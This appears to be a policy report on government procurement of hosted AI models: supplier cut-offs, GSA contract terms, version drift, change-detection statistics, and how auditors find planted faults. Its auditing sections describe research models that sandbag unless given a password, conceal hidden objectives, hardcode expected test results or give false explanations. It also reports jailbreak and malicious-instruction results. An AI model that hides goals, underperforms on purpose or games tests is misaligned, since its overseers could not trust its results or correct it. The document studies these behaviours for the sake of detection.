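Berger's legal analysis, *Microsoft's Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech's Intermediary Role* (2025), takes both sides of the affair seriously. Courts tend to defer to security agencies, especially in wartime, and Unit 8200 had strong reasons to expand its surveillance after failing to foresee the Hamas attack of October 2023. If the state's own watchdogs do not restrain an agency, a company that refuses to host its work may be one of the few outside checks on it. On this view, Microsoft enforced a rule that the ministry had accepted, and was if anything too lenient. Human Rights Watch's *Palestine* (2025) describes a letter in which rights groups asked Microsoft to suspend any other business contributing to grave abuses by Israeli government bodies. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), the campaign group No Azure for Apartheid complained that most of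 the military's contract remained intact.

Berger also calls the company's power a "kill switch" and worries about how firms will use it. A company could end a service without notice while holding a security agency's sensitive data. Israel Hayom warned that Western technology firms are subject to political pressure, public opinion and US law. Microsoft investigated the alleged breach, judged it and imposed the penalty. It gave the ministry a chance to show that its use was legitimate, but the ministry could not appeal to an independent body before losing the service. Another supplier could use the same procedure against a lawful programme just because it had become unpopular.

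Microsoft's decision looks justified on the evidence the company described, because its terms were explicit and its own records supported part of the allegation. The episode gives less support to the claim that a private firm can stop a state's operations, because the unit had moved its recordings by the time Microsoft acted and nobody has shown that the surveillance stopped. A deployer with no backup and no warning would have fared much worse than the unit did.

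According to +972 Magazine, Israel's Justice Ministry warned in a 2022 legal opinion that European human rights laws might lead to orders "to prevent or restrict services" to Israel. One source said using Microsoft's cloud cost significantly more than buying servers and processors would have. Others said the archive was too big for military servers alone, so it is unclear whether the unit could have avoided depending on Microsoft's cloud.

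A government can also try to remove the supplier's right to suspend service. In October 2025 the Guardian and its partners reported that Israel's Nimbus contract, under which Google and Amazon provide cloud services to the state, forbids the companies from cutting off access even if Israel breaches their terms of service. Such a clause protects a ministry if a supplier changes its mind, but it also removes a check on the government that Microsoft's critics wanted the company to use more often.

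By May 2026 the defence establishment had moved some of its cloud systems to Amazon and Google, according to JNS, which expected the ministry to renew its main Microsoft contracts later in the year on a smaller scale. Microsoft plans to vet national security work more thoroughly before signing, according to The National's *Microsoft to strengthen human rights governance after review* (2026). That would suit both parties better than another cut-off, because a ministry refused before it signs has not yet built anything on the service.

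## US civilian agencies that buy models as a service

American civilian agencies mostly use commercial language models by sending requests over a network to machines that somebody else runs, as Israel's defence ministry did with Microsoft's models. An agency can buy access from the company that trained the model, from a reseller, or from a cloud company such as Amazon or Google. Sometimes the model comes inside another firm's product. In each case, the agency does not have the model's weights and depends on its contract, its own staff and the existence of other suppliers.

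### From a dollar per agency to a price per token

The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for the rest of the federal government, began signing "OneGov" agreements with AI companies in August 2025. GSA (2025) announced that agencies could buy OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise for $1 per agency. The product had previously cost $191 per user per year, according to the Washington Examiner's *GSA partners with OpenAI to give federal agencies access to ChatGPT*. Within a week Anthropic also offered Claude for $1, though the reseller Carahsoft listed only the Haiku and Sonnet models, which are smaller than Anthropic's Opus.

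Google, xAI and Perplexity each charged less than 50 cents per agency. GSA's *Buy SI* page ("SI" stands for "super intelligence") still listed those offers in late November 2026. While two other companies' $1 offers lasted, an agency could have signed up with all five companies for $3.14.

Low prices made it easy to keep a second supplier ready. They also let agencies build work around tools without ever budgeting for their normal price. OpenAI's new agreement, in force since October 2026, charges by the token at a 50% discount until December 2028. Anthropic's agreement of 27 October gives 40% off until January 2029. Wilkinson (2026), in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*, describes agencies dealing with their dependence on promotional prices and cites a warning from the research firm Gartner that token billing makes costs hard to predict.

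For simple work, the bill may still be small. Suppose the benefits office from the first section sends 900 claims a day, each of about 26,000 tokens, at an invented list price of $3 per million tokens. Reading them would cost about $70 a day, or $42 after a 40% discount, which is far less than the wages of the 30 caseworkers the office would need if it gave up the model. Programming tools that send many requests for each task can cost far more. Neither new agreement has a minimum spend, so an agency pays nothing after it stops using the model.

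GSA also runs USAi, a shared platform where agencies can test and use models from several companies. It was free when it opened in August 2025. Since about the start of September 2026, agencies have had to pay a platform fee plus the cost of usage, as Will (2026) reported in *USAi is no longer free for federal agencies, website update says*. In return, GSA handles the buying and testing, according to Bracken (2026) in *What do agencies get now that USAi isn’t free?* A small agency without its own testers can use the platform to compare models before choosing one. But GSA can remove a supplier from the platform for every agency at once.

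### What the contracts promise

OMB's memo M-25-22 tells agencies to guard against vendor lock-in through contract terms on knowledge transfer, data and model portability, licensing and transparent pricing. It also bars suppliers from training commercial models on an agency's non-public data without the agency's explicit consent. The memo covers solicitations issued from about October 2025, a few weeks after the first $1 deals.

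Portability is limited for a closed-weight model behind an API, because the supplier will not hand over the weights. An agency can take its own data and instructions to another supplier, but it then has to test whether those instructions work with the new model.

The other memo, M-26-04, requires agencies buying a language model to ask for at least the supplier's acceptable use policy, guidance for users, a way to report bad outputs, and a model card or something similar. A model card summarises how the supplier trained and tested the model and what risks it found. It can show an agency whether the supplier tested for a weakness that matters to the agency's work, but the agency has to trust the results. The card describes the model at release, so it may be out of date a year later. The executive order behind the memo tells agencies to avoid demanding the model's weights where practicable.

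GSA's own contract clause goes further. Its first widely circulated draft came out on 6 March 2026, a week after the president ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. According to Gibson Dunn's *GSA AI procurement rules would introduce new disclosure and use rights requirements*, the draft would have given the government an irrevocable licence for "any lawful" use, which the Pentagon had also demanded of Anthropic. GSA published a revised draft in June. According to the law firm PilieroMazza, it covered only contracts under which a language model processes government data, but imposed more detailed duties.

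In late September GSA issued the clause as a "class deviation", a departure from its regulations that works as policy until GSA withdraws it or completes a formal rule. Contracting officers could use it at once, and it took effect on 19 October. The formal rulemaking, with another round of public comment, has no date yet. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, sets out the main terms:

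- The government may suspend use of the model at any time. The June draft had allowed this only until the supplier fixed a performance problem.
- The government may run automated tests of the model for bias, truthfulness, safety and other factors.
- The contractor must report certain harmful changes to the model within seven calendar days.
- If the government ends a contract because of the contractor's failings, the contractor's liability for decommissioning costs stops at 25% of the value of the affected order.

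The right to test is probably the most useful of these, because suppliers' ordinary terms sometimes restrict testing. The right to suspend adds less, because an agency that pays by the token can stop sending requests. The 25% cap helps little on a cheap order, since it would come to 25 cents on a $1 order. An agency that leaves for political reasons could not recover even that, because the contractor would have done nothing wrong. None of these terms requires a supplier to keep a model running.

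Companies objected to the June draft mainly because they thought it made the wrong party responsible. Palantir, whose software gives customers access to other companies' models, called it "irrational" to hold a platform provider accountable for models it does not control. It asked GSA to withdraw the rule and denied that GSA had the authority to make one for the whole government. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that Nvidia was worried about publishers of open-weight models. A publisher may never see government data or have any relationship with the agency using its model, and could not meet the duties that contractors would have to pass on. Nvidia feared that this would shut open models out of government contracts.

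GSA partly accepted both points. The final clause passes duties to subcontractors only if they handle government data, and requires "best efforts" in vetting them, but the main contractor remains responsible for carrying it out. Models are exempt from the requirements on foreign control if their data and code are published along with their weights, but not if only the weights are. This is awkward for an agency trying to avoid lock-in, because another host could run an open-weight model, yet a contractor has more paperwork for it than for a fully open one.

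GSA has mostly removed the demand for "unbiased AI principles" that civil liberties groups disliked. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation still objects to the government's right to test for "unsolicited ideological content", because an official could apply it to any opinion the government dislikes. *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026) also quotes Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, who thinks officials could still use the clause to put political pressure on a supplier but have less room to do so than under the drafts. GSA says OpenAI's new OneGov agreement already includes the agency's AI terms.

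### Agencies drop Claude in February 2026

On 27 February 2026, after the Pentagon and Anthropic failed to agree on limits to military use, President Trump ordered every federal agency in a social media post to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE all use of Anthropic's technology" (US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, 2026). He gave "Agencies like the Department of War", the administration's name for the Defense Department, six months to phase it out. The same day, GSA removed Anthropic from USAi and from the Multiple Award Schedule, the main catalogue from which agencies buy.

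The State Department had to replace the model behind StateChat, a chatbot that thousands of employees use to summarise, draft and translate. It switched from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to OpenAI's GPT-4.1. News of the switch was out by 3 March, and Nextgov/FCW's *State offloads Claude as underpinning model in flagship StateChat* (2026) confirmed it from an internal document within about two weeks of the order. Employees who had built their own assistants on Claude had until 6 March to move them to another company's model.

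The department switched quickly because StateChat already worked with several models. FedScoop's *NASA chatbots, Treasury coding, OPM drafting* reports that a person who knew the system said the order had vindicated this design. But the new model, GPT-4.1, was older. Its training data stopped in May 2024, compared with June 2025 for the Claude version, so it would have no information on who won the November 2024 presidential election unless the surrounding software supplied it. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.1 from ChatGPT two weeks before the order, though it still offered the model over its API. The department probably chose GPT-4.1 because it had already approved the model for StateChat.

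FedScoop asked other agencies what they were doing in early March:

| Agency | Use of Claude | Replacement | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treasury | Programming, by about 100 engineers | OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini, with xAI's Grok on trial | Within days |
| Health and Human Services (HHS) | Department-wide access | None named | Access off at once, "temporarily" |
| Office of Personnel Management | Summaries, drafting and decision support, still on trial | None named | Shortly after the order |
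| International Trade Administration | Planned automation of reports | None named | Use over by early March |
| NASA | Two chatbots, a pilot and a planned one | None named | Within six months |

A Treasury spokesman said the migration had "proceeded easily". He had an incentive to say so because the Treasury secretary had announced the change, but the claim is plausible, because programmers can run the code a new assistant writes and see whether it works. An office that uses a model to summarise letters can't check a replacement so quickly, and none of the statements FedScoop collected includes test results for one. The Office of Personnel Management expected no effect because it had barely started using the old model.

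An agency cannot suspend a model everywhere if it does not know which of its contractors use it, and some agencies may not have known how much they depended on Claude. FedScoop examined the lists of AI uses that 20 agencies had published for 2025. About half mentioned Claude or Anthropic, which FedScoop thought was almost certainly an undercount. Treasury's list left Claude out. The Department of Veterans Affairs reviewed cybersecurity incidents with a product from Andesite AI, which used Claude through Amazon's cloud. HHS told the technology chiefs of its divisions to identify such dependencies first and not make changes yet.

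Officials also had little formal guidance on how to carry out the president's post. By April there were no government-wide instructions, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. NASA understood the six-month period to apply to it, while HHS switched Claude off and waited to hear more.

This was a fairly easy test of whether agencies could leave a supplier. Anthropic had not cut anyone off, rival models were on sale under similar agreements, and most of the uses FedScoop described were internal or experimental. Agencies showed that they could stop using a supplier within days, but not that they could replace a model without losing quality in work such as deciding benefit claims. The Pentagon's longer phase-out was a harder test.

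### After the court orders

On 26 March, federal judge Rita Lin paused the president's order because it was probably unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public statements. Her injunction took effect on 2 April and stopped the agencies in the case from carrying out the order. The injunction did not require anyone to buy or use Claude, so the State Department could keep GPT-4.1 if it preferred that model or did not want the trouble of switching back.

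GSA announced the next day that it was restoring Anthropic to its position before 27 February. It promised to offer Claude in GSA Chat, in "external facing services" and in the Multiple Award Schedule. Both commitments suggest that Claude returned to USAi, which serves other agencies and had carried Claude before the order. But GSA did not name USAi in the announcement, and its November price list gives the platform's fee without listing its models.

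On 27 August a judge made the ban on enforcing the measures permanent, according to CBS News' *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic*. Civilian agencies could now sign longer contracts with less risk that the same order would take effect again, though Anthropic's legal fight with the Pentagon continued.

Weekly active users of Claude for Government rose about eightfold from February to late October, according to Anthropic's *Expanding our partnership with GSA* (2026), though the company gave no starting number. HHS, which had disabled Claude in February, has since made Anthropic a sole-source award (one without competing bids). Agencies seem to have treated the February order more as an interruption than as a reason to avoid relying on one company.

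### How a model changes behind an API

A program that calls a hosted model specifies which version to use. Suppliers usually offer dated versions, sometimes called snapshots, and shorter names that point to whichever snapshot they currently recommend. If an agency uses the short name, the supplier can switch it to a new model without any change to the agency's software. The agency can avoid this by specifying a snapshot, which is called version pinning.

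A new version of a model can be better overall but worse at a particular task. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Chen, Zaharia and Zou found that the March 2023 version of GPT-4 could tell prime numbers from composite ones 84% of the time, and the June version 51% of the time. This was partly because the June version was less likely to follow an instruction to reason step by step. An agency whose instructions rely on how a model currently behaves can lose accuracy in the same way.

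Once the supplier retires a snapshot, requests for it fail. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model. That may be enough time to rerun a set of test claims and adjust the instructions, but it is tight if the agency also needs a new security approval. A cloud host can retire models on a different timetable. NASA's list for 2025 named Claude Sonnet 3.5 as the model for both its chatbots, although Anthropic had retired that model from its own API in October 2025.

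A pinned version can also behave differently because the supplier changes the software or hardware around it, deliberately or by mistake. The supplier may tighten a filter that checks requests before they reach the model, and the filter may then block a medical letter describing an overdose. The supplier may also change the chips or the way it stores the weights. In September 2025 Anthropic explained that three infrastructure bugs had made some of Claude's answers worse over the previous weeks. One bug sent requests to servers set up for a different kind of request, and in its worst hour it affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic's own tests had missed the problems users reported.

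GSA's clause addresses part of this. It requires the contractor to report, within seven calendar days, a material change that increases bias, weakens guardrails or makes the model less accurate or truthful. The benefits office would process 4,500 claims in the five working days of that period. A filter that refuses more requests does not weaken the guardrails, so the agency would have to argue that the filter had made performance worse. The clause also depends on the contractor noticing the fault.

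### Catching a change with 1,000 test cases

The agency can check for changes itself by periodically running a fixed set of test cases. If a model gets 900 of 1,000 cases right and a month later gets 880, the drop of 2 percentage points may be due to chance.

If the agency treats the two runs as independent samples, it can calculate how much the scores would vary by chance:

uncertainty of one score = √(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000) = 0.95 points

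uncertainty of the difference = 0.95 × √2 = 1.34 points

smallest clear change = 1.96 × 1.34 = 2.6 points

The 1.96 sets the usual 95% level, which means that if nothing had changed, only one comparison in twenty would show a gap this big in either direction. A fall of less than about 2.6 points, or 26 cases, could therefore be chance. The agency would need four times as many cases to halve this threshold.

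But the runs are not independent, because they use the same cases. A claim with illegible handwriting is hard both times. Most of the uncertainty in the calculation above comes from the possibility that one sample happened to contain harder cases, which cannot happen when the cases are identical. The agency can look only at the cases whose results changed between runs.

Suppose 22 cases went from right to wrong and 8 from wrong to right. The score has fallen by only 1.4 points, well below 2.6. But if the model were no worse, the 30 changed cases should split roughly evenly, like 30 coin tosses. A split at least as uneven as 22 to 8 happens by chance less than 2% of the time, so the fall is probably real. Statisticians call this McNemar's test.

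The advantage depends on how consistently the model answers. As a rule of thumb, the net change must exceed 1.96 times the square root of the number of changed cases. With 30 changed cases, the threshold is about 11. If the results were independent, about 180 cases would change, and the threshold would be 26 again. Language models often give different answers to the same question because they pick words partly at random, so the agency should run the test twice on the first day to see how many results change on their own.

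Comparing results case by case can also reveal problems that don't show up in the overall score. If 60 cases change from right to wrong and another 60 from wrong to right, the model still scores 90%, but 120 claimants would get a different result. The agency would want to know whether the 60 new mistakes mostly affect people with disabilities.

### Tests that look for any change at all

A test that only scores answers as right or wrong misses changes that don't affect the score. *Model Equality Testing* (2024), by Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin, presents a way to check whether an API is serving the advertised model. The method collects several answers to each prompt from both the API and a trusted copy of the model, then measures whether answers from the two sources differ more from each other than answers from the same source do.

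With an average of only 10 answers per prompt, the test typically caught an altered model about three times in four (a median power of 77.4%). The alterations included fine-tuning and quantisation, which stores the weights less precisely to save memory. The researchers also tested 31 commercial services that offered four of Meta's open-weight Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven gave answers that did not match those produced by the weights Meta had published.

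An agency that uses a closed model does not have the weights, so it has no trusted copy to compare the service against. It can only compare the model's current answers with answers it saved earlier. That can reveal a change since the agency started saving answers, but it cannot show whether the supplier was running the promised model in the first place.

In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), Cai and colleagues found that tests based only on text are poor at detecting deliberate substitution when the supplier makes small changes to the model or sends only some requests to a cheaper one. A dishonest supplier could also recognise a well-known benchmark and send its questions to the better model. The agency's own claims are harder to recognise if it keeps them private and mixes them with ordinary work. Tests using log probabilities, the model's numerical estimates of how likely each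 possible next token is, gave stronger results, but many APIs do not reveal them.

Monitoring can be very cheap where log probabilities are available. Chauvin and colleagues' *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a method that requests a single token from the model, records the probabilities and compares their averages over time. The method detected a single step of fine-tuning at about a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods. Comparing saved text outputs would rarely reveal such a small change, because the model would usually choose the same words.

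In 2026 several of the same researchers adapted the idea to APIs that return only text. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* uses prompts for which two possible next tokens are almost equally likely. A slight change to the weights can make a model that used to give either token start to favour one. The method needed neither the weights nor the token probabilities, and it cost about 30 times less than existing methods.

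Such sensitive tests will also react to harmless changes, and they do not measure whether an agency's summaries have got worse. The agency could sensibly run one of them every day as an alarm, and run the 1,000-claim test both at regular intervals and whenever the alarm goes off. The claims test will also produce false alarms. If the agency runs it every week at the 95% level, an unchanged model will appear to have changed two or three times a year.

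## What auditors find with and without the weights

An agency that reruns the same 1,000 claims every month will catch only the faults that show up in those claims. It could easily miss a model that summarises claims well but tilts its policy advice towards another country's interests. To learn how well auditors can uncover such faults, researchers plant them in models and have human or automated auditors look for them without being told what they are. The researchers can then compare what auditors find with and without the weights.

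### A model with a concealed aim

In March 2025, Anthropic published the best-known exercise of this kind, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, by Marks and colleagues. It concerns a weakness in how companies train chatbots. During part of training, a program called a reward model scores the chatbot's answers, and the chatbot learns to give answers that score well. If the reward model consistently misjudges some kinds of answer, the chatbot may learn to give high-scoring answers that serve the user badly.

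To give a model this aim, the researchers first trained it on invented documents describing 52 supposed quirks of reward models, such as giving recipes higher scores if they contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit 47 of the quirks. It also exploited the other five, which suggests that it had acquired a general aim of getting high scores from reward models rather than just learning the 47 behaviors it was trained on. Finally, they trained it not to reveal the aim when asked.

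Four teams investigated the model without knowing any of this. The three teams that had the weights and the training data found the aim, but the fourth, which could only send requests over an API, did not. The successful teams searched the training data, tried prompts meant to make the model reveal what it would normally withhold, and used sparse autoencoders, which split the activity inside a model into thousands of components that people can often label by topic. A team that finds a component about flaws in reward models, for example, can then search for that topic in the training data, where the invented documents describe the flaws explicitly.

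The winning teams also had the training data, which weakens their success as evidence for the value of weights, because finding the invented documents in that data was close to finding the answer. A government that downloads an open-weight model usually gets the weights without the training data, and none of the four teams worked under those conditions. The paper also introduced a technique that requires neither weights nor training data. The auditor makes the model write the user's side of a conversation, which may reveal information that the model's ordinary replies leave out. But this requires an interface that accepts raw text, and many suppliers offer only a chat format.

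### Models that underperform on purpose

A model that sandbags, meaning that it hides its abilities in a test, could be approved for uses that its real abilities make dangerous. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes how the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, and its partners tried to detect sandbagging. One group prepared five models, all open to full inspection. Two scored well below their ability on some tests unless the request contained a password, and the other three did not sandbag. A second group had to identify which models were sandbagging.

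In their first 160 person-hours, these auditors could read the models' answers, vary the prompts and use probes, small classifiers meant to detect signs of deception in a model's internal activity. They judged only one of the five models correctly, missing one of the sandbagging models and accusing all three honest ones. The probes were more useful than the answers alone but also raised false alarms.

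The auditors then got another 80 hours and permission to train the models on up to 16 correct examples. This time they judged two of the five models correctly. Coin tosses would get two or three right on average and at most one right about 19% of the time, so five models are too few to show that the auditors did worse than chance.

Training was more useful than the final score suggests. After training on a single correct answer from the test, every sandbagging model performed at its full ability. Some models that were not sandbagging also improved, so an improvement did not prove sandbagging.

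A deployer that can train its copy of a model may therefore be able to remove the problem without knowing whether it was there. Taylor and colleagues recommend such training to developers as a short-term measure, but warn that a model locked with a password may be easier to unlock than one that underperforms for other reasons. To do the training, the deployer needs either the weights or a fine-tuning service from the supplier.

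### Fifty-six models and thirteen sets of tools

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) was that year's most useful comparison of auditing tools. The researchers made 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and trained them all not to admit it. Some models flattered every user. Others quietly favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions, or gave only positive feedback to people who worked at Anthropic.

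The auditor was a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It prompted each model, used any extra tool the researchers had given it, and submitted ten guesses. Another language model graded the guesses against the correct answer. The auditor made 16 attempts at each of the 56 models with each set of tools, or 896 attempts per set.

| Tools in addition to ordinary chat | Access needed | Hidden behaviour found |
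|---|---|---|
| None | Chat | 35.5% |
| A helper model writes openings for the model to continue as plain text | Raw text | 58.0% |
| A helper model sets up conversations in which the model writes the user's turns | Raw text | 53.2% |
| A helper model writes the first words of the model's answers | Control over how an answer begins | 51.6% |
| Steering the model's internal activity towards honesty | Weights | 22.3% |

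The three best tools were all black-box. Without the helper model, they were no better than ordinary chat because the auditor seldom used them well. They also need more access than many commercial services allow, so an agency with API-only access might not be able to use any of them. An agency running an open-weight model on its own machines could use all three, so it would benefit from holding the weights even if it never looked inside them.

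White-box tools gave mixed results. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the milder training against confessing. On models with the tougher training against confessing, they did 3 to 4 percentage points worse than chat alone. Their output was long and noisy, and the auditor often drew the wrong conclusion from it. For example, one model cheated at programming by writing the expected test results into its code. The sparse autoencoder picked up activity related to the format of programming competitions, but the auditor asked general questions about puzzles and missed the cheating.

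A better auditor might find more with the same tools. But *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field from November 2026, still reports no clear gains for AI auditors from current tools of this kind. These include activation oracles, models trained to describe another model's internal activity in words.

Even the best result leaves many faults undetected. Suppose one model in ten has a hidden fault, and an audit finds 58% of such faults and never raises a false alarm. A clean audit would lower the chance of a fault from 10% to about 4.5%. A real agency would do worse, because nobody could tell it which of the auditor's ten guesses was right, so it would have to check them all.

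### When looking inside helps

White-box tools should help most when a model gives a false account of its own decisions, for example if a benefits model based a decision on the claimant's age but gave income as the reason. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 720 small models. Each model answered yes or no to cases described by ten facts, using a hidden rule that depended on one to four of those facts. The researchers trained some models to explain their rule truthfully, some to give a false explanation and some to give none. An AI auditor saw ten cases with the model's answers, sometimes with the output of one extra tool, and had to predict the model's answers to other cases.

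Asking the model for explanations worked at least as well as any white-box tool when the explanations were truthful. When they were false or missing, tools that measure how strongly each fact affects the answer improved accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. Sparse autoencoders and several other well-known tools gave no reliable benefit.

Zhong and colleagues also proved a limit on what any such tool can add:

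largest possible gain in accuracy = √(½ × extra information)

"Extra information" means what the tool's output reveals about the model's next answer beyond what the auditor already knows from the earlier answers, the explanation and the new case. It is measured in nats, and a fair coin toss carries about 0.69 nats. If the tool adds 0.005 nats, the accuracy of the auditor's predictions can rise by at most 5 percentage points. If the auditor can already predict the answer, the tool adds no extra information, however much it shows about the model's internal workings.

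Unlike the auditors in *Pando*, who could not choose their ten cases, a benefits office can test a model with cases of its own, even over an API. It can send the same claim twice, changing only the claimant's age. If the answer changes consistently over many such pairs, the office has good evidence that age affects the answer, whatever reason the model gives.

The type of fault also matters. *How to train your model organism* (2026) describes audits of models with planted biases in medical decisions. All three white-box tools helped auditors find racial bias, but one, steering, made age bias harder to find. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) points out that narrow training plants the behaviours in these tests, and that tools that find them may not find faults that arise by accident equally well.

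### DeepSeek's weights on American machines

The US government tested the Chinese company DeepSeek's models without needing a supplier's permission. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), compared three of them with four American models on 19 benchmarks. CAISI ran DeepSeek's models from downloaded weights rather than through the company's API, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*.

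NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* gives the main results:

- On software engineering and cybersecurity, the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model.
- One American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best for similar performance.
- Agents, meaning programs that let a model take actions such as sending email, were on average 12 times as likely to obey malicious instructions if they used DeepSeek's most secure model as if they used leading American ones.
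- With a common jailbreak, a way of wording requests to get round guardrails, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests. The American models complied with 8%.
- DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives.

All of these are black-box findings, since each comes from counting what the models did. Having the weights still mattered, because DeepSeek could not see the questions, change the model halfway through or cut off the testers. It also kept some of the benchmarks private. A benefits office that sends its 500 test claims to a supplier's API has none of these protections.

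The jailbreak figures may exaggerate the difference between the models themselves. Two of the American models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, are closed, so CAISI could reach them only through services that may have added filters. A ministry that ran DeepSeek's weights could add its own filters, but the figures are a fair warning to one that plans to run the weights without them.

The evaluation also had a political purpose. The president's AI plan had directed CAISI to study Chinese models, and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the results showed that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". Because the weights are public, researchers who doubt the findings can repeat the tests that used public benchmarks, but not those that used private ones.

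NIST later evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI. The model was more capable than earlier open-weight models but behind leading American ones on software engineering and cybersecurity tasks. It was heavily censored in Chinese and relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. A government that tested it only in English would have missed most of the censorship, with or without the weights.

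### Testing a closed model with the supplier's consent

Guardrails can hide what a closed model is able to do. If the public version refuses to attack a computer network, testers learn little about whether it could. They need access to a version with the guardrails off, which the supplier can provide without handing over the weights.

The UK institute tested two OpenAI models in this way and published the results on 1 December 2026 in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. With safeguards off and no human help, both models broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network in every run they completed. The network had no planted weakness, and both models did original security research to get in. The median cost with GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. But nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than intended.

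Progress had been fast. UK AISI had earlier reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete an easier 32-step attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The December results supported OpenAI's decision to put the Astra models in its "Critical" category for cybersecurity, which covers models that can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help.

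A government with skilled testers and a cooperative supplier can learn a great deal about a closed model without possessing it. But if the testers study a version without guardrails, they learn little about how the version on sale will summarise a medical letter.

More access would not always have helped. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, tested Claude Mythos 5 over an API in June 2026, shortly before the Commerce Department's order led Anthropic to disable it. METR (2026) ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks. It had too few hard tasks to establish an upper limit on the model's abilities, and would have needed harder ones even with access to the weights.

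### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began to let outside evaluators work inside the companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun to receive "employee-like access". The company said it could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive. The evaluators would see more than the public does and report their conclusions.

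*Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that the six had company equipment and desks. According to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026), Anthropic cannot stop them from publishing their conclusions but can require them to remove certain sensitive information.

METR's first report under high access, on the pace of Anthropic's own research, came out on 5 November and showed how much that exception matters. METR estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The work took about two and a half full-time people eleven weeks and included about fifteen staff interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic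 in October 2026* (2026) says that the evaluators could share their main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence they found most informative.

METR could at least disclose the redactions and say whether its findings depended on them. It could also disagree with Anthropic, which had given it a private version of a risk report and other unpublished data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's models in July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. An outside tester with only API access could hardly have reached that judgement, because it rested on internal data about how the company works.

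Redactions on this scale are avoidable. Earlier in 2026, METR studied the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which gave it access to their most capable internal models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) says the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced that the company had signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each for a limited assignment. Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's internal tests of model behaviour, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months looking for signs that models try to subvert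 OpenAI's controls. OpenAI offers assessors access to training data, source code and unfinished versions of models where their work requires it.

Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but may not ask it to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes these terms and welcomes the choice of assessors, but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September.

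The companies also choose who evaluates them. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators publish because they feared losing trade secrets. One person with knowledge of past dealings said the information a company most wants to protect can be what an evaluator needs to judge a risk. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled way to fund their work.

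A ministry can read the published reports, but it has no say over what the evaluators examine. Their assignments concern models that deceive, sabotage or speed up AI research, so a benefits office will not learn from their reports whether a model leaves out disabilities. A government that needs the redacted evidence could ask for a contract clause that lets a cleared official see it. A large defence customer is more likely to get such a clause than a small benefits office.

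### Is black-box access enough?

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Casper and colleagues argued that auditors who see only inputs and outputs can miss important failures and often cannot explain the ones they find. With white-box access, auditors can use the model's internal calculations to search for harmful inputs, study how it reaches an answer, and fine-tune it to bring out hidden abilities. Casper and colleagues also called for "outside-the-box" access to information such as training data, documentation and internal test results. They did not ask companies to give away their weights, since auditors can work on the company's premises or through a controlled interface.

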